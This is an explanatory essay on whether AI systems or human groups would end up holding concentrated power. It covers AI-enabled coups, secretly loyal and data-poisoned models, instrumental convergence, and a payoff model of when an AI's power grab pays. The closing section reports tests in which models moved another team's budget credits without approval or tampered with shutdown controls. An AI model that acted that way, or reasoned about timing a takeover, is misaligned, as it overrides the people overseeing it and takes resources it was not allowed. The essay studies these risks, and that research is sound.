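# Will AI systems themselves, rather than people, end up holding concentrated power?

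## What it means for an AI system to hold power

Power is concentrated when one actor or a very small group makes the decisions that matter and nobody else can check or remove it. Most research on how artificial intelligence (AI) could concentrate power concerns people, such as company heads, heads of state or generals who might use AI to take control of a country and keep it. Other research concerns AI systems that might take control on their own behalf. The two overlap in the late stage, when AI does most of the work of research, production, administration and fighting, and none of it depends on human labour any longer. A ruler in that period would command a vast AI workforce, and it is unclear whether the ruler would still be in charge.

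Following the sociologist Max Weber, Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* defines power as an actor's ability to bring about the results it prefers, even if others resist. Concentration becomes extreme when AI lets one actor or a small group acquire power, the actor uses it to disempower a majority of people, and the resulting order becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. This is a high bar, since no country today earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%, according to *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours. Even a coup in the strongest country would not meet it alone, because no existing government makes all the important decisions in the world. Concentration is also not in itself a catastrophe. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), anyone who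 predicts catastrophe from it still has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

Power has stayed dispersed partly because those who seek it need other people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate. In the late stage that need disappears, and workers can no longer withhold anything the ruler wants by striking.

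A misaligned AI has aims that differ from those its developers or operators intended, though it need not be malicious. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and competently made its way to the old place, an aim nobody had intended. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive control on their own behalf, against or without human wishes. In a human takeover, one person or a small group gains decisive control by using AI that serves them. This is usually called an AI-enabled coup when the target is a state and AI does work that once needed many human supporters.

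*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) applies words like "aim" and "want" to AI systems in a functional sense. In this sense, a corporation can "want" higher profits without having any feelings about them, and an AI system that behaves in a sufficiently goal-directed way can count as setting goals, whether or not it is conscious.

### Two routes that differ in one step

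The researcher Tom Davidson reduces each of the two kinds of takeover to three steps. "Superhuman" here means better than the top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence.

| Step | AI takeover | Human takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humanity develops superhuman AI | Humanity develops superhuman AI |
| 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
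| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

The two outcomes differ only in the middle step. An AI system that can disable an army on a general's orders can also do it without them, so evidence that AI is becoming capable enough for the final step is evidence for both outcomes. Judging which is more likely requires evidence about the middle step, specifically how often developers fail to give their systems the aims they intended, and how few people end up directing the systems that work as intended.

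The two middle steps in the table can happen together. A small group might show every outward sign of controlling a system that is misaligned, and the final step would then go differently from what the group expected. 80,000 Hours lists this risk among the reasons why power might stay distributed, because people tempted to seize power may hold back if they fear that the AI could turn on them.

This is also why the question of whether AI will "overtake" people as the holder of concentrated power has two readings. It can be a comparison between rival outcomes, in which case it asks whether an AI takeover is likelier than a human one. Or it can be about a sequence, in which a person takes power first and an AI system later displaces that person. The readings can give opposite answers. Leaving aside any drift of power to AI that nobody seized, the chance that AI holds power in the end is

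P(AI seizes power directly) + P(people seize power) × P(AI displaces them, given that they seized it).

Suppose, using invented numbers for illustration, that direct AI takeover has a 5% chance and human takeover a 20% chance, and that AI later displaces the human rulers in half of those cases. People are then four times as likely as AI to seize power initially, but AI is more likely to hold it in the end, by 15% to 10%. Even if human takeover is more likely, we cannot conclude who will end up in charge without considering what happens to the new rulers afterwards.

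### Nominal and effective control

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of power that discussions of AI takeover often conflate. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do, while power-to is the ability to take a broad range of actions. The usual argument that AI systems would seek power is about power-to, since money, energy and technology help with almost any goal. But one party's gain in power-to need not be another's loss. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich while everyone else becomes healthier. An argument that AI systems would gain power-to therefore needs a further step to show that humans would be disempowered.

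Bales distinguishes three forms that disempowerment could take. In domination, someone holds illegitimate power over others. A basketball coach who directs a team with its consent and for its good has power over the players but does not dominate them. Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a flourishing life, which includes getting food and shelter and forming social ties. Disenfranchisement happens to humanity as a species, when AI systems rather than humans play the key role in determining how civilisation develops.

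Disenfranchisement, domination and incapacitation do not always occur together. Bales describes a future in which people keep most of the Earth's resources and live well on them while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Nobody in that future is incapacitated, but humanity is still largely disenfranchised. Under a human dictator, people may be dominated and incapacitated, but humanity is not disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because the whims of one human being still steer civilisation.

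Disenfranchisement means losing influence, and formal authority is a poor guide to who has influence. A ruler who is formally entitled to decide has nominal control, but if an AI system's aims prevail when they conflict with the ruler's, the system has effective control.

If a ruler has always got what he asked for, that is very weak evidence that he is in control, because he may never yet have asked for anything the system's aims ruled out. The system may also have shaped his wishes. Bales notes that AI systems could influence civilisation indirectly by shaping human preferences and beliefs; he does not count this as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues. For the test, the relevant wish is the one the ruler would have formed on honest information.

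It also matters which conflicts one looks at, and the decisive ones are over the system's own goals and its continued operation. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they insist on asking both who is in control and at what level. A head of state who accepts the system's choice on every tank contract has given up little if he can still change its goals or switch it off. If he can do neither, he has given up a great deal, even if he gets his way on every contract.

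### Four cases

If a dictator's AI carries out his every order, the dictator holds the power, however capable the system is, because his aim prevails. That does not make his subjects any safer. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) explains that a fully aligned system will pursue the goals of the humans it answers to, even if those goals are thoughtless or malicious, and will do so with enough power to dominate everyone else.

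A small change to the design reverses the answer. Suppose the developers build the system to enact the dictator's values as they stood on the day of training, and give him no way to change it later. It behaves just like the obedient system until he changes his mind. After that, it follows its fixed aims over his new wishes. Chin and colleagues count the inability to change goals as one way control fails. 80,000 Hours warns that a government run by AI could even preserve a dead leader's values permanently. The system in this variant holds effective control even though it is not misaligned, since it has exactly the aims its makers gave it.

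When a president is a figurehead for an AI system, the law and the test identify different holders of power from the start. The president signs the orders and receives the salutes, but the president's wishes are not carried out whenever they conflict with the system's aim. A figurehead is easily confused with the ruler of an AI-dependent regime, a government whose human rulers hold office but cannot govern, fight or stay informed without their AI systems. Those rulers keep effective control as long as the systems serve their aims, but if a conflict arises, they have no other army or civil service to turn to.

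Many AI systems with no single ruler are harder to classify. Millions of them might run firms, courts and ministries, each with a modest goal of its own. Bales allows that the actions of many such systems might cumulatively disenfranchise humanity without any of them aiming at it, and Chin and colleagues argue more generally that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Human aims fail the test in this case, but no other aim clearly passes it. Some accounts of gradual disempowerment end this way, with people losing influence step by step because AI replaces them, though no AI has planned it. This would be a grave loss, but it would be concentrated power only if the systems coordinated closely enough to act as one.

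The most awkward case is a dominant AI that still heeds human wishes. People ordinarily get what they ask for, but only because the system's aims include listening to them, and nobody could do anything if those aims changed. Some philosophers hold that the ability to control others illegitimately is domination even if it is never exercised. Bales sets that stricter view aside and concentrates on active domination, which is absent here. The test supports the stricter view, at least on the question of who holds power, because the system would prevail in a conflict over its own goals or its shutdown. An AI that nobody can check or remove holds concentrated power even if it is kind. If people knowingly set up this arrangement, no AI takeover occurred, because the system did not gain control against or without their wishes.

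### Whether the distinction is worth drawing

Some people who work on power concentration question whether it is useful to separate human from AI cases, Rose Hadshar reports in *New 80k problem profile*. Some say most takeovers will involve both human and AI power-seeking, so the distinction will be blurry at the time. Others say that even if it eventually becomes clear whether a human or an AI is in charge, it matters little, because most of the value of the future is lost either way.

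Hadshar's 80,000 Hours overview concedes much of this. It draws no clean line between AI takeover and human takeover, and it treats neither as obviously much worse. It still covers only human power concentration, on the grounds that some dynamics are specific to human actors and that a finer division of the problem is helpful. The two kinds of takeover might also lead to quite different futures. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that future AI systems may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected human would. If that is even roughly right, it matters a lot which kind of takeover happens.

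*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of differences in opinion about AI risk, attributes to eight speakers the view that AI systems are tools without independent will, so any danger to civilisation comes from the people who misuse them. On that view, an AI could no more hold power than a tank could. But the test of effective control is whether a system reliably brings about outcomes that the people nominally in charge of it oppose and cannot prevent. This depends on how the system behaves, and does not require it to have a will in any rich sense.

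The complaint about blurriness seems correct as a forecast, but it is a reason to look past job titles, not to drop the distinction. Researchers already need the distinction when they design experiments. *PowerBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, covers how a model helps a user who wants to shift power, but not the model's own power-seeking. A model could do well on one and badly on the other. The complaint about value depends on the premise that both outcomes forfeit nearly all value, which the Forethought argument puts in doubt. The distinction also matters to someone planning to seize power with AI, because he would want to know whether he would get to keep it.

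### From tool to institution

Control could pass to AI systems through a handoff, in which people give them first work, then the checking of that work, and finally decisions. Chin and colleagues offer a way to track this by breaking the pursuit of any goal into a loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do and intervening. When AI is a tool, a person senses and decides, uses the system for part of the intervention, and can stop using it if the result is poor.

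When AI is a workforce, people still set the goals but do little of the work. In an invented scenario in the 80,000 Hours overview, an American "Oversight Council" of officials and AI company executives directs hundreds of millions of AI workers by 2032 and controls most of the tax base. The president proposes to block a merger between two AI companies. The council's economic models, which run on technology from one of those companies, predict that blocking it would cause economic collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped.

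By 2035 in the same scenario, AI runs the institutions. AI systems draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and determine what information reaches the council's other members. Sensing, deciding and intervening now all depend on AI, so a human stays in control only if the systems' goals match that human's own. In the scenario, they match those of the company executives, whose vision prevails in every major decision. If the executives' systems were misaligned, the proposals and briefings could look much the same, but the executives would be in the same position as the president was in 2032.

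## Why a human group might seize power first

The executives who dominate the council in that scenario didn't have to overthrow anyone, because they already ran the company, sat on the council and could lawfully give orders to its AI workers. No AI system starts with any of these advantages, and this human head start is the main argument for expecting people to seize power first.

In the past a head start was not enough to seize power, because would-be rulers depended on people who could refuse to help. In 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. A third official obeyed, so refusal can delay a leader without stopping him. Refusal can also work after a coup. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of military rulers in Ghana who handed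 power back to a more democratic government because so much of society had turned against them. He adds that with sufficiently capable AI, they might have replaced the people who would not cooperate.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a few people, or even one, could use AI to do without other people's cooperation. It assumes superhuman AI and robots that can fully replace soldiers, both of which were far beyond the technology of April 2025, when the paper was written.

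### Coups as coordination problems

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions were sometimes enough. *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, explains how so small a force can win, drawing on 471 coup attempts and 300 hours of interviews with participants. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Few officers want to fight their own countrymen, and none wants to end up on the losing side, so they back whoever they expect the others to back.

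A simplified version of one officer's choice shows how this works. Suppose that ending up on the losing side would cost him c, that standing by a government he prefers is worth b to him, and that he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p. If he joins, he expects to lose (1 − p)c. If he stays loyal, he expects to lose pc but gains b. He does better by joining when

p > 1/2 + b/(2c).

If an officer cares a tenth as much about staying loyal as about avoiding the losing side, he joins once he puts the coup's chances above 55%. An army in which most officers prefer the government may still desert it if the plotters can convince enough of them at once that the coup is likely enough to succeed. This is why plotters seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. They also commonly call the senior commanders together, declare that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and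 count on nobody objecting.

The historian Danny Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, accepts much of this but thinks Singh underrates conviction. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In Japan in 1936, rebel officers seemed to be gaining support until the emperor ordered the army to put them down, and after that nobody whose support mattered could back them. In the terms used above, loyalty to the emperor made b larger than c, so people would not have backed the coup however likely they thought it was to succeed. In Turkey in 2016, rebels took over a major television station, but the president reached the nation through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks.

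Plotters have to win over human officers, whether those officers follow their expectations or their convictions, but whoever controls a robot soldier's training and chain of command decides in advance which side it is on. The whole army doesn't have to be automated. Davidson thinks it would be enough if 10% of the military's AI systems were loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. AI could also help plotters win over the remaining officers. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues describe, plotters hack the AI adviser that most of the army uses, and it tells everyone at the same moment that the coup has broad military support.

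### Loyal workforces, secret loyalties and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues name three risk factors: AI workforces openly loyal to one leader, AI systems secretly loyal to someone, and a few people having exclusive access to the strongest systems.

An openly loyal AI workforce favours whoever already heads an institution, above all a head of state. It requires large-scale deployment of AI and robots good enough to replace soldiers or officials, and a leader with enough authority to decide whom the systems obey. A president might argue that military AI should follow the commander-in-chief, as soldiers do, while tension with a rival state creates pressure to deploy quickly. The developers might then train the systems to obey both the law and the president without settling which comes first. Davidson is not confident that the US Constitution, read line by line, would forbid a robot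 army loyal to the president, although he thinks such an army would clearly violate its intent. Even well-meaning designers would struggle to specify what the army should do when the president and the courts disagree about what is legal.

Davidson and colleagues do not expect this kind of loyalty by default, because military systems will attract scrutiny. Military procurement is also notoriously slow, but Hadshar said in an 80,000 Hours interview that this worries her more than it reassures her. An army with little practice in vetting AI could have to adopt it in a rush, much as the Manhattan Project compressed the development of the atomic bomb into a few years.

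Secret loyalties favour the executives of AI companies. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI system as secretly loyal when it advances a specific actor's interests without operators, auditors or users being told. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains that such loyalties range in scope from a fixed action set off by a fixed trigger to a system that continuously judges for itself when and how to help its principal, the person it secretly serves. A coup would need something close to the more flexible end of this range.

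To create a secret loyalty in an AI system, someone has to control its training and hide what they did. That is hard while hundreds of engineers work on a model. It becomes easier once AI does the research, because a chief executive could have AI systems insert the loyalty without engineers' help. Those systems could then build it into the next generation, and so on until a secretly loyal generation reaches the armed forces. Government officials, senior employees and foreign states might also try. One method is data poisoning, which means planting corrupted examples in a model's training data (Forethought, *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, 2026).

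The evidence so far shows only limited versions of secret loyalty. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small models to favour one politician in narrow circumstances. Tests from outside mostly missed the loyalty, but a check of the training data caught it. Kwon and colleagues also point to a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Neither case comes close to a system that could plan for its principal over years. An executive who planted such a loyalty would also risk someone keeping a copy of the model and discovering the loyalty later with a better test. And an automated army would probably run on hundreds of specialised systems, and the company's AI would somehow have to bring them all under the executive's control.

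Exclusive access also favours company executives, who have it by default, whereas a head of state would have to intervene in the company or bring AI development under government control. Such access requires one project to be well ahead of the others and a few people to control its best systems. According to a rough calculation by Davidson and colleagues, the largest AI company could have computers capable of about 10²³ operations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI is as efficient as the brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies of its AI. Each would work 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 1,800 for an American worker, so together they would be equivalent to between 5 million and 50 billion people. For comparison, about 20 million people work in research and development worldwide.

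Davidson and colleagues think the upper end of the range is more plausible. At the lower end, the executive has a quarter of the world's research staff, which is a huge advantage but may not be enough to overpower a state. At the upper end, he might secretly design and build an army of drones, or hack the state's existing drones. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says it is much less clear that exclusive access would be enough on its own. He thinks its most obvious use would be to work out how to get loyal AI systems into the army and the government.

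### The argument from timing

A president could seize power with a robot army that can do what soldiers do and follows orders. The plan is obvious, so the president would not need brilliant advice. An AI system acting for itself would also have to hide its aims from its developers, judge when to act, and gain control of weapons, money or computers that nobody meant it to control. If AI improves gradually, it will be able to do what the president needs before it can take power on its own.

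Davidson makes a similar argument about company executives. He strongly expects secret loyalties to become feasible before scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims to gain power later. A scheming model has to work out on its own how to pass tests, whereas an executive could assign a million AI researchers to train a secretly loyal model to pass them. Davidson likens this to the difference between what he can figure out in a few seconds and what a large civilisation can achieve through concerted research.

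The argument that a human group might seize power first is weaker than it looks, because a misaligned AI might also start with some power. By the time a president has a robot army, AI is already running it, so a misaligned system there would have the same weapons as soon as he did. The president's remaining advantage is that he can give orders openly, while the system has to conceal its aims until it acts.

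People might also have only a short time in which they could seize power and AI couldn't. Davidson and colleagues expect that once AI automates AI research, the capabilities that matter for a coup could all arrive at around the same time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at the ordinary pace of progress people could seize power two years before AI could. If research then ran ten times as fast, that lead would shrink to about ten weeks. A president who still had to get his robots through procurement and the courts could easily take longer than that.

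### The argument from success

If developers learn to align AI reliably, AI takeover becomes unlikely. Human takeover could remain likely, because people plotting to seize power need AI systems that obey them. Suppose each risk starts at 10%, and better alignment cuts the risk of AI takeover to 2%. Human takeover then makes up five-sixths of the total risk, up from half, even though it is no more likely than before.

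A human group could still seize power first if efforts to align AI fail. The plotters might trust a system that hid its misalignment, and their coup could succeed for a while before the system took power for itself.

The argument from success depends on what the systems are aligned to. Aligned systems will help with a coup if they reliably obey their commander, but will refuse if they reliably obey the law. So if alignment succeeds, humans can take over only where would-be rulers, or people willing to serve them, choose the systems' aims. This is easiest to imagine where few checks on power remain. Davidson considers the risk very large in China and Russia, because their leaders start from such a strong position.

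He puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a figure he calls "very made up", and gives roughly the same figure for AI takeover. So he does not rank human takeover as clearly more likely, despite the arguments about timing and success.

### Whether rivals or time would undo the advantage

Competition between companies with similar AI would do most to weaken the corporate routes to power. Two companies that train their models separately could check each other's models for secret loyalties. An army could also use one company's system to control a robot and the other's to shut it down, so a plotter would have to corrupt both. Exclusive access to the most capable AI would largely disappear too. Even then, Davidson and colleagues see a serious risk from both executives and officials, though seizing power would be much harder for executives.

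A head of state would keep most of his advantage even if his opponents had equally good AI. The robots belong to the government, so opponents couldn't install their own AI on them. Even excellent legal and political advice from that AI wouldn't give them the authority to command the army. The timing argument therefore holds fairly well for presidents despite competition between companies, but poorly for chief executives unless one company pulls far ahead.

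Davidson and colleagues argue that a coup in the country leading in AI could eventually give the coup's leaders control of the rest of the world. But they note that if the new rulers control only one state, other states could prevent them from making their rule permanent.

Even a ruler with no foreign rivals would depend on every later generation of his AI systems being as loyal as the one that brought him to power, and the timing argument does not show that this would hold.

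By replacing people with AI to take power, the ruler also makes disloyal AI systems harder to detect. The soldiers, officials and engineers he replaced could have refused his orders, but they were also the people best placed to notice an AI system that was not serving him. When AI replaces a company's researchers, its chief executive can insert a secret loyalty into its AI systems without witnesses, but unintended misalignment can also go unnoticed. Hadshar points out that automated staff cannot oppose a power grab as the employees they replaced could have, and that AI systems may have no good way to blow the whistle. An engineer who would have exposed the secret loyalty might also have reported signs of misalignment, and a battalion that would have refused to fire on protesters might have helped to disable drones that stopped obeying.

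## When a misaligned AI would have reason to take power, and what tests show

A misaligned system that ran a president's drones would have the means to turn on him, but misalignment alone doesn't give it a reason to. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Its makers didn't intend that aim, but the system might still serve the president faithfully for decades. Anyone who expects an AI takeover has to explain why an unintended aim would lead a system to seek power, and why it would seek enough to displace the people it works for.

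### Why almost any goal might call for power

The usual explanation for why a misaligned AI would have reason to take power is the instrumental convergence thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2012. The thesis is that certain intermediate goals help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. A system whose goal is to cure a disease and one whose goal is to win at chess will both do better if they keep running and have more computers. Bostrom said little about power as such, but Tarsney (2025) notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that many later researchers have treated it as one of these intermediate goals.

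Thorstad objects that the thesis combines claims of very different strength. The weakest, that power would be useful for many goals, is hard to deny. But it doesn't follow that agents will pursue power, because they usually care about more than one thing. Thorstad could use the money in a bank, but he wouldn't rob it even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. To predict a takeover, one must make the even stronger claim that agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity.

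Several researchers have tried to close this gap with mathematics. The best-known result, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, is easiest to see in a small case. Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room with two states and settle in whichever it prefers. Three different rewards can be assigned to these three states in six ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only two. In the other four, a patient agent does best by avoiding shutdown. If the room had 99 states, avoiding shutdown would be best in 99% of the possible assignments. Turner and colleagues prove a general version, in which most ways of assigning rewards favour keeping options open.

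The theorem counts possible reward functions, but an agent acts on the one it has, and developers don't pick rewards at random. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) repeats a comparison by the researcher Ben Garfinkel: most arrangements of car parts don't form a working car, but that is no reason to doubt that a particular car will work. Thorstad adds that the counting gives odd results. In Thorstad's example, the single shutdown state is replaced with a large network of harmless states, where the agent can count sheep in thousands of ways but can never leave. By the same theorem, most reward functions now favour entering the network. If that is right, developers have an easy way to retire an AI system. But if a sensible agent would see little difference between counting sheep there and being shut down, the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

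Thorstad also doubts that developers will build systems misaligned enough to accept a catastrophe to gain power. The known examples of unintended goals mostly involve very simple systems, such as an agent that learned to collect keys and ignored the chests they were meant to open. Language models understand human values far better. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model knows what people want, but it is weaker evidence about the model's own aims, because a system hiding its aims would give the same answer.

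### What Carlsmith's conditions require

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends the worry about power-seeking but thinks his earlier work relied on too vague a version of instrumental convergence. He now sets out what has to be true of an AI system before it would rationally try to take power.

To seek power, a misaligned AI must be able to search for plans and choose between them, and its behaviour in the case at hand must come from such a plan. It must stick to the plan long enough to carry it out. It must also consider plans that involve taking power, and it might not, just as a person sent to fetch coffee doesn't consider conquering the world to make sure of getting it.

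At least some of the system's goals must also concern outcomes in the world, over a period long enough for it to gain power and use it. For example, a system whose only goal is to finish a piece of code in ten minutes has no reason to pursue a plan that takes a year.

Carlsmith expects AI agents to meet most of these conditions by default, because companies are trying to build assistants that can run a business or carry out a scientific experiment. He is less sure that they will have a long time horizon, since many useful jobs are short. But a system could acquire one by accident, for instance if it learned to avoid harm and came to count harm in the distant future. In the late stage, many systems would need a long horizon because military procurement and economic policy take years.

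The remaining condition concerns incentives. Carlsmith compares the AI system to an employee who is thinking of hacking her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would then have to live on the run. Her decision depends on how useful she would find the money, but also on how much she likes her present life, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught.

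### When an attempt pays

Let p be the system's chance of success if it tries to take power. S is the value it places on succeeding, after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the steps along the way. F is the value of trying and failing, and B is the value of the best peaceful alternative, which will usually be to go on cooperating. An attempt pays if

p·S + (1 − p)·F > B.

The numbers below are invented, on a scale where success is worth 1.

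| Situation | p | S | F | B | Value of an attempt | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak system | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.05 | No |
| Strong system | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Strong system, better terms for cooperating | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | No |
| Strong system, failure very costly | 0.6 | 1 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | No |
| Overwhelmingly strong system | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.99 | Yes |

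The weak and strong systems in the first two rows have identical values. The weak one cooperates and the strong one rebels only because their chances of success differ. Either better terms for cooperating or a bad enough outcome from a failed rebellion is enough to keep the strong system peaceful.

According to Carlsmith, most of the classic arguments are about an overwhelmingly strong system. If success is nearly certain, the consequences of failure hardly matter and the condition is close to S > B, so a slight preference for having power is enough. Such a system would also have so many ways to take over that it could probably find one that avoided anything it disliked doing. Bostrom described an AI that is told to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to check, again and again, that it has made one. That behaviour makes sense only if taking over the world has almost no downside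 for the AI.

For any system short of this, the argument depends on the details of its values and situation. Carlsmith is much less sure that the incentives will favour power-seeking than that AI agents will have the necessary capacities and goals.

### How running institutions changes the choice

A model that only answers questions on a company's servers has almost no chance of taking over a country, whatever its goals. Its chance rises as people give it institutions to run. An AI that controls an army has weapons, and it can also stand by while another AI tries to take power. An AI that controls factories can repair and replace its machines without human help. An AI that runs laboratories might train the next generation of AI and also do the safety checks that would otherwise reveal its aims.

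A system with all three could take power by carrying on with its work and no longer taking instructions. It wouldn't have to break in anywhere, so a strong aversion to hacking or lying might not stop it. A failed attempt could also have milder consequences for the system, because a government that can't feed or defend its people without AI would find it hard to punish the system by switching it off.

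The effect on p depends on how many separate systems share the work. Suppose taking power requires the AI in the army, the factories and the laboratories to act together, and each has a 50% chance of being misaligned. If three companies built them independently, the chance that all three are misaligned is 12.5%, but if they are copies of one model, it could be as high as 50%. Carlsmith points out that copies of a model will tend to share its faults, and that some correlation is likely even between companies that use similar training methods. Separate misaligned systems would still have to coordinate, and if their aims differed they would have to share what they gained, which lowers S for each of them.

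Carlsmith thinks humanity may well avoid building a single system that could take over on its own. He is less hopeful about avoiding what he calls a global vulnerability condition, in which people stay in charge only because AI systems choose not to seek power or because active efforts to restrict them succeed. People will probably rely on powerful AI systems to keep other powerful AI systems in check, and the systems doing the checking could also rebel.

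Running institutions could also make cooperation more attractive to an AI. A system that already directs most of a country's research may get much of what it wants by carrying on, so a takeover would add little. That would change if the country's ruler decided to retrain the system. Cooperating would then mean giving up its goals, so the value of cooperating (B) would fall just when the chance of a successful takeover (p) was high.

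People could also try to raise B. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* notes that developers can make an AI system more satisfied with cooperating, and may have moral reasons to do so. A government might promise never to delete the system, give it a share of resources for its own projects, or grant it legal rights. In the table, raising B from 0.3 to 0.7 keeps the strong system peaceful.

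But the system would have to believe the offer. Suppose it thinks people will keep their promise with probability q, and a broken promise would leave it with the original 0.3. Cooperating is then worth 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which exceeds the 0.6 it expects from an attempt only if q is above 0.75. A dictator whom no court can overrule may struggle to make a promise that credible. Some offers would also raise p. For example, an AI system with a right to own property could use its earnings to prepare a later attempt.

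### Objections to the thesis

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that extreme power is generally no more useful for achieving a goal than moderate power. On this view, a system whose goal is to run a good hospital needs staff and medicines, and has little use for the rest of the planet. It might do better to specialise in medicine than to accumulate power, and disempowering humanity would also have drawbacks. S may therefore be hardly any larger than B in the inequality.

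In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung reply that disempowering humanity would take a sufficiently superior system little effort and bring it large benefits. They also distinguish open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, from closed-ended ones, such as having fun tonight. More resources nearly always help with an open-ended goal, and they think developers have strong incentives to build systems that pursue such goals. Having a better way to reach a goal doesn't rule out seeking power as well. People drink water to stay alive and also look after their health in other ways, and an AI that can do many things at once could likewise treat its patients while accumulating power.

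This reply works best for a system so strong that it hardly risks failure. For a system with a 60% chance of success, Sharadin's objection keeps much of its force, because there are real downsides to weigh against the benefits. The system's goal also matters. If the goal is closed-ended and nearly achieved, the system might value cooperation at 0.95. It would then need a better than 95% chance of success, even if a failed attempt carried no penalty.

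Another objection is that trained AI systems may not pursue overall goals at all. Some forms of reinforcement learning strengthen whichever responses have earned rewards before, which could produce a collection of competing habits, each triggered by particular circumstances. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes a system made of a huge number of if-then rules that reliably tidies a house but never looks for new ways to do it. She also imagines AI that makes business plans for Walmart without inventing technology to manipulate shoppers' brains. She argues that businesses will prefer less relentless systems if those that relentlessly maximise a goal are difficult to use without causing damage.

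Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that a system trained in this way can still learn to plan, and that developers should expect general-purpose systems to do so because planning is useful. Even without planning, they argue, habits that lead to power might survive training because they work. They base this last point partly on the theorem that most reward functions favour power, which is open to Thorstad's criticisms. The reply about planning is more convincing, at least for the late stage, because a system that commands an army must deal with situations nobody prepared it for, and fixed habits would serve it badly. But this only shows that the system has the capacities Carlsmith lists, and a system can plan very well and still refuse to pursue certain plans.

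Gradual change is another reason to doubt that a misaligned AI would have reason to take power. If AI systems gain strength slowly, there may be a long period in which none of them can defeat everyone else. Agents with different values and unequal strength often do better by trading than by fighting, and a wealthy AI system might welcome property laws that protect it from other AI systems. As people become weaker, they also become less of a threat, so an AI system would gain less by removing them. It could grow rich by selling its work without risking a takeover attempt.

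The argument is persuasive while p is low and people have something to offer. In the late stage, people no longer provide the labour or the soldiers, and the reasons to compromise may disappear, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's reply to Sharadin suggests. A patient system could also cooperate now and act later. If its chance of success is 5% today and it expects 60% in ten years, waiting is worth up to 0.6, compared with 0.05 for trying now. It would act on a lower chance if developers might discover and change its aims in the meantime. Gradual change therefore delays an attempt more reliably than it prevents one. And if AI systems lawfully acquired nearly everything, people could lose their influence without any takeover.

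Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the argument from instrumental convergence credible, but say that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

### How models behave in tests

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven kinds of routine computing work, such as dealing with a budget shortfall or finishing an analysis before a machine shut down. Every task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as moving credits from another team's budget without approval or tampering with the controls that would switch off the model's machine. Each model did eight versions of each task three times, for a total of 1,680 trials.

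The models took the shortcut in 86 trials, or 5.1%. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. When the official procedure was open and the rules forbade the shortcut, models took it in 4 of 210 trials. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, the number rose to 37. Telling a model that success was critical made no difference. In two versions of the test that permitted the shortcut, models took it 7.6 percentage points less often when it was useless for the task.

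These results fit the inequality fairly well. Blocking the official procedure lowers B, because the best honest alternative is then to leave the job unfinished. Making the shortcut useless lowers S. So current models respond to what an action would gain them, as the instrumental convergence thesis requires. But they took shortcuts to finish work people had given them. In one trial with the official procedure blocked, GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5, in the same position, reported the shortfall and stopped. The researchers found no evidence of coherent planning against users.

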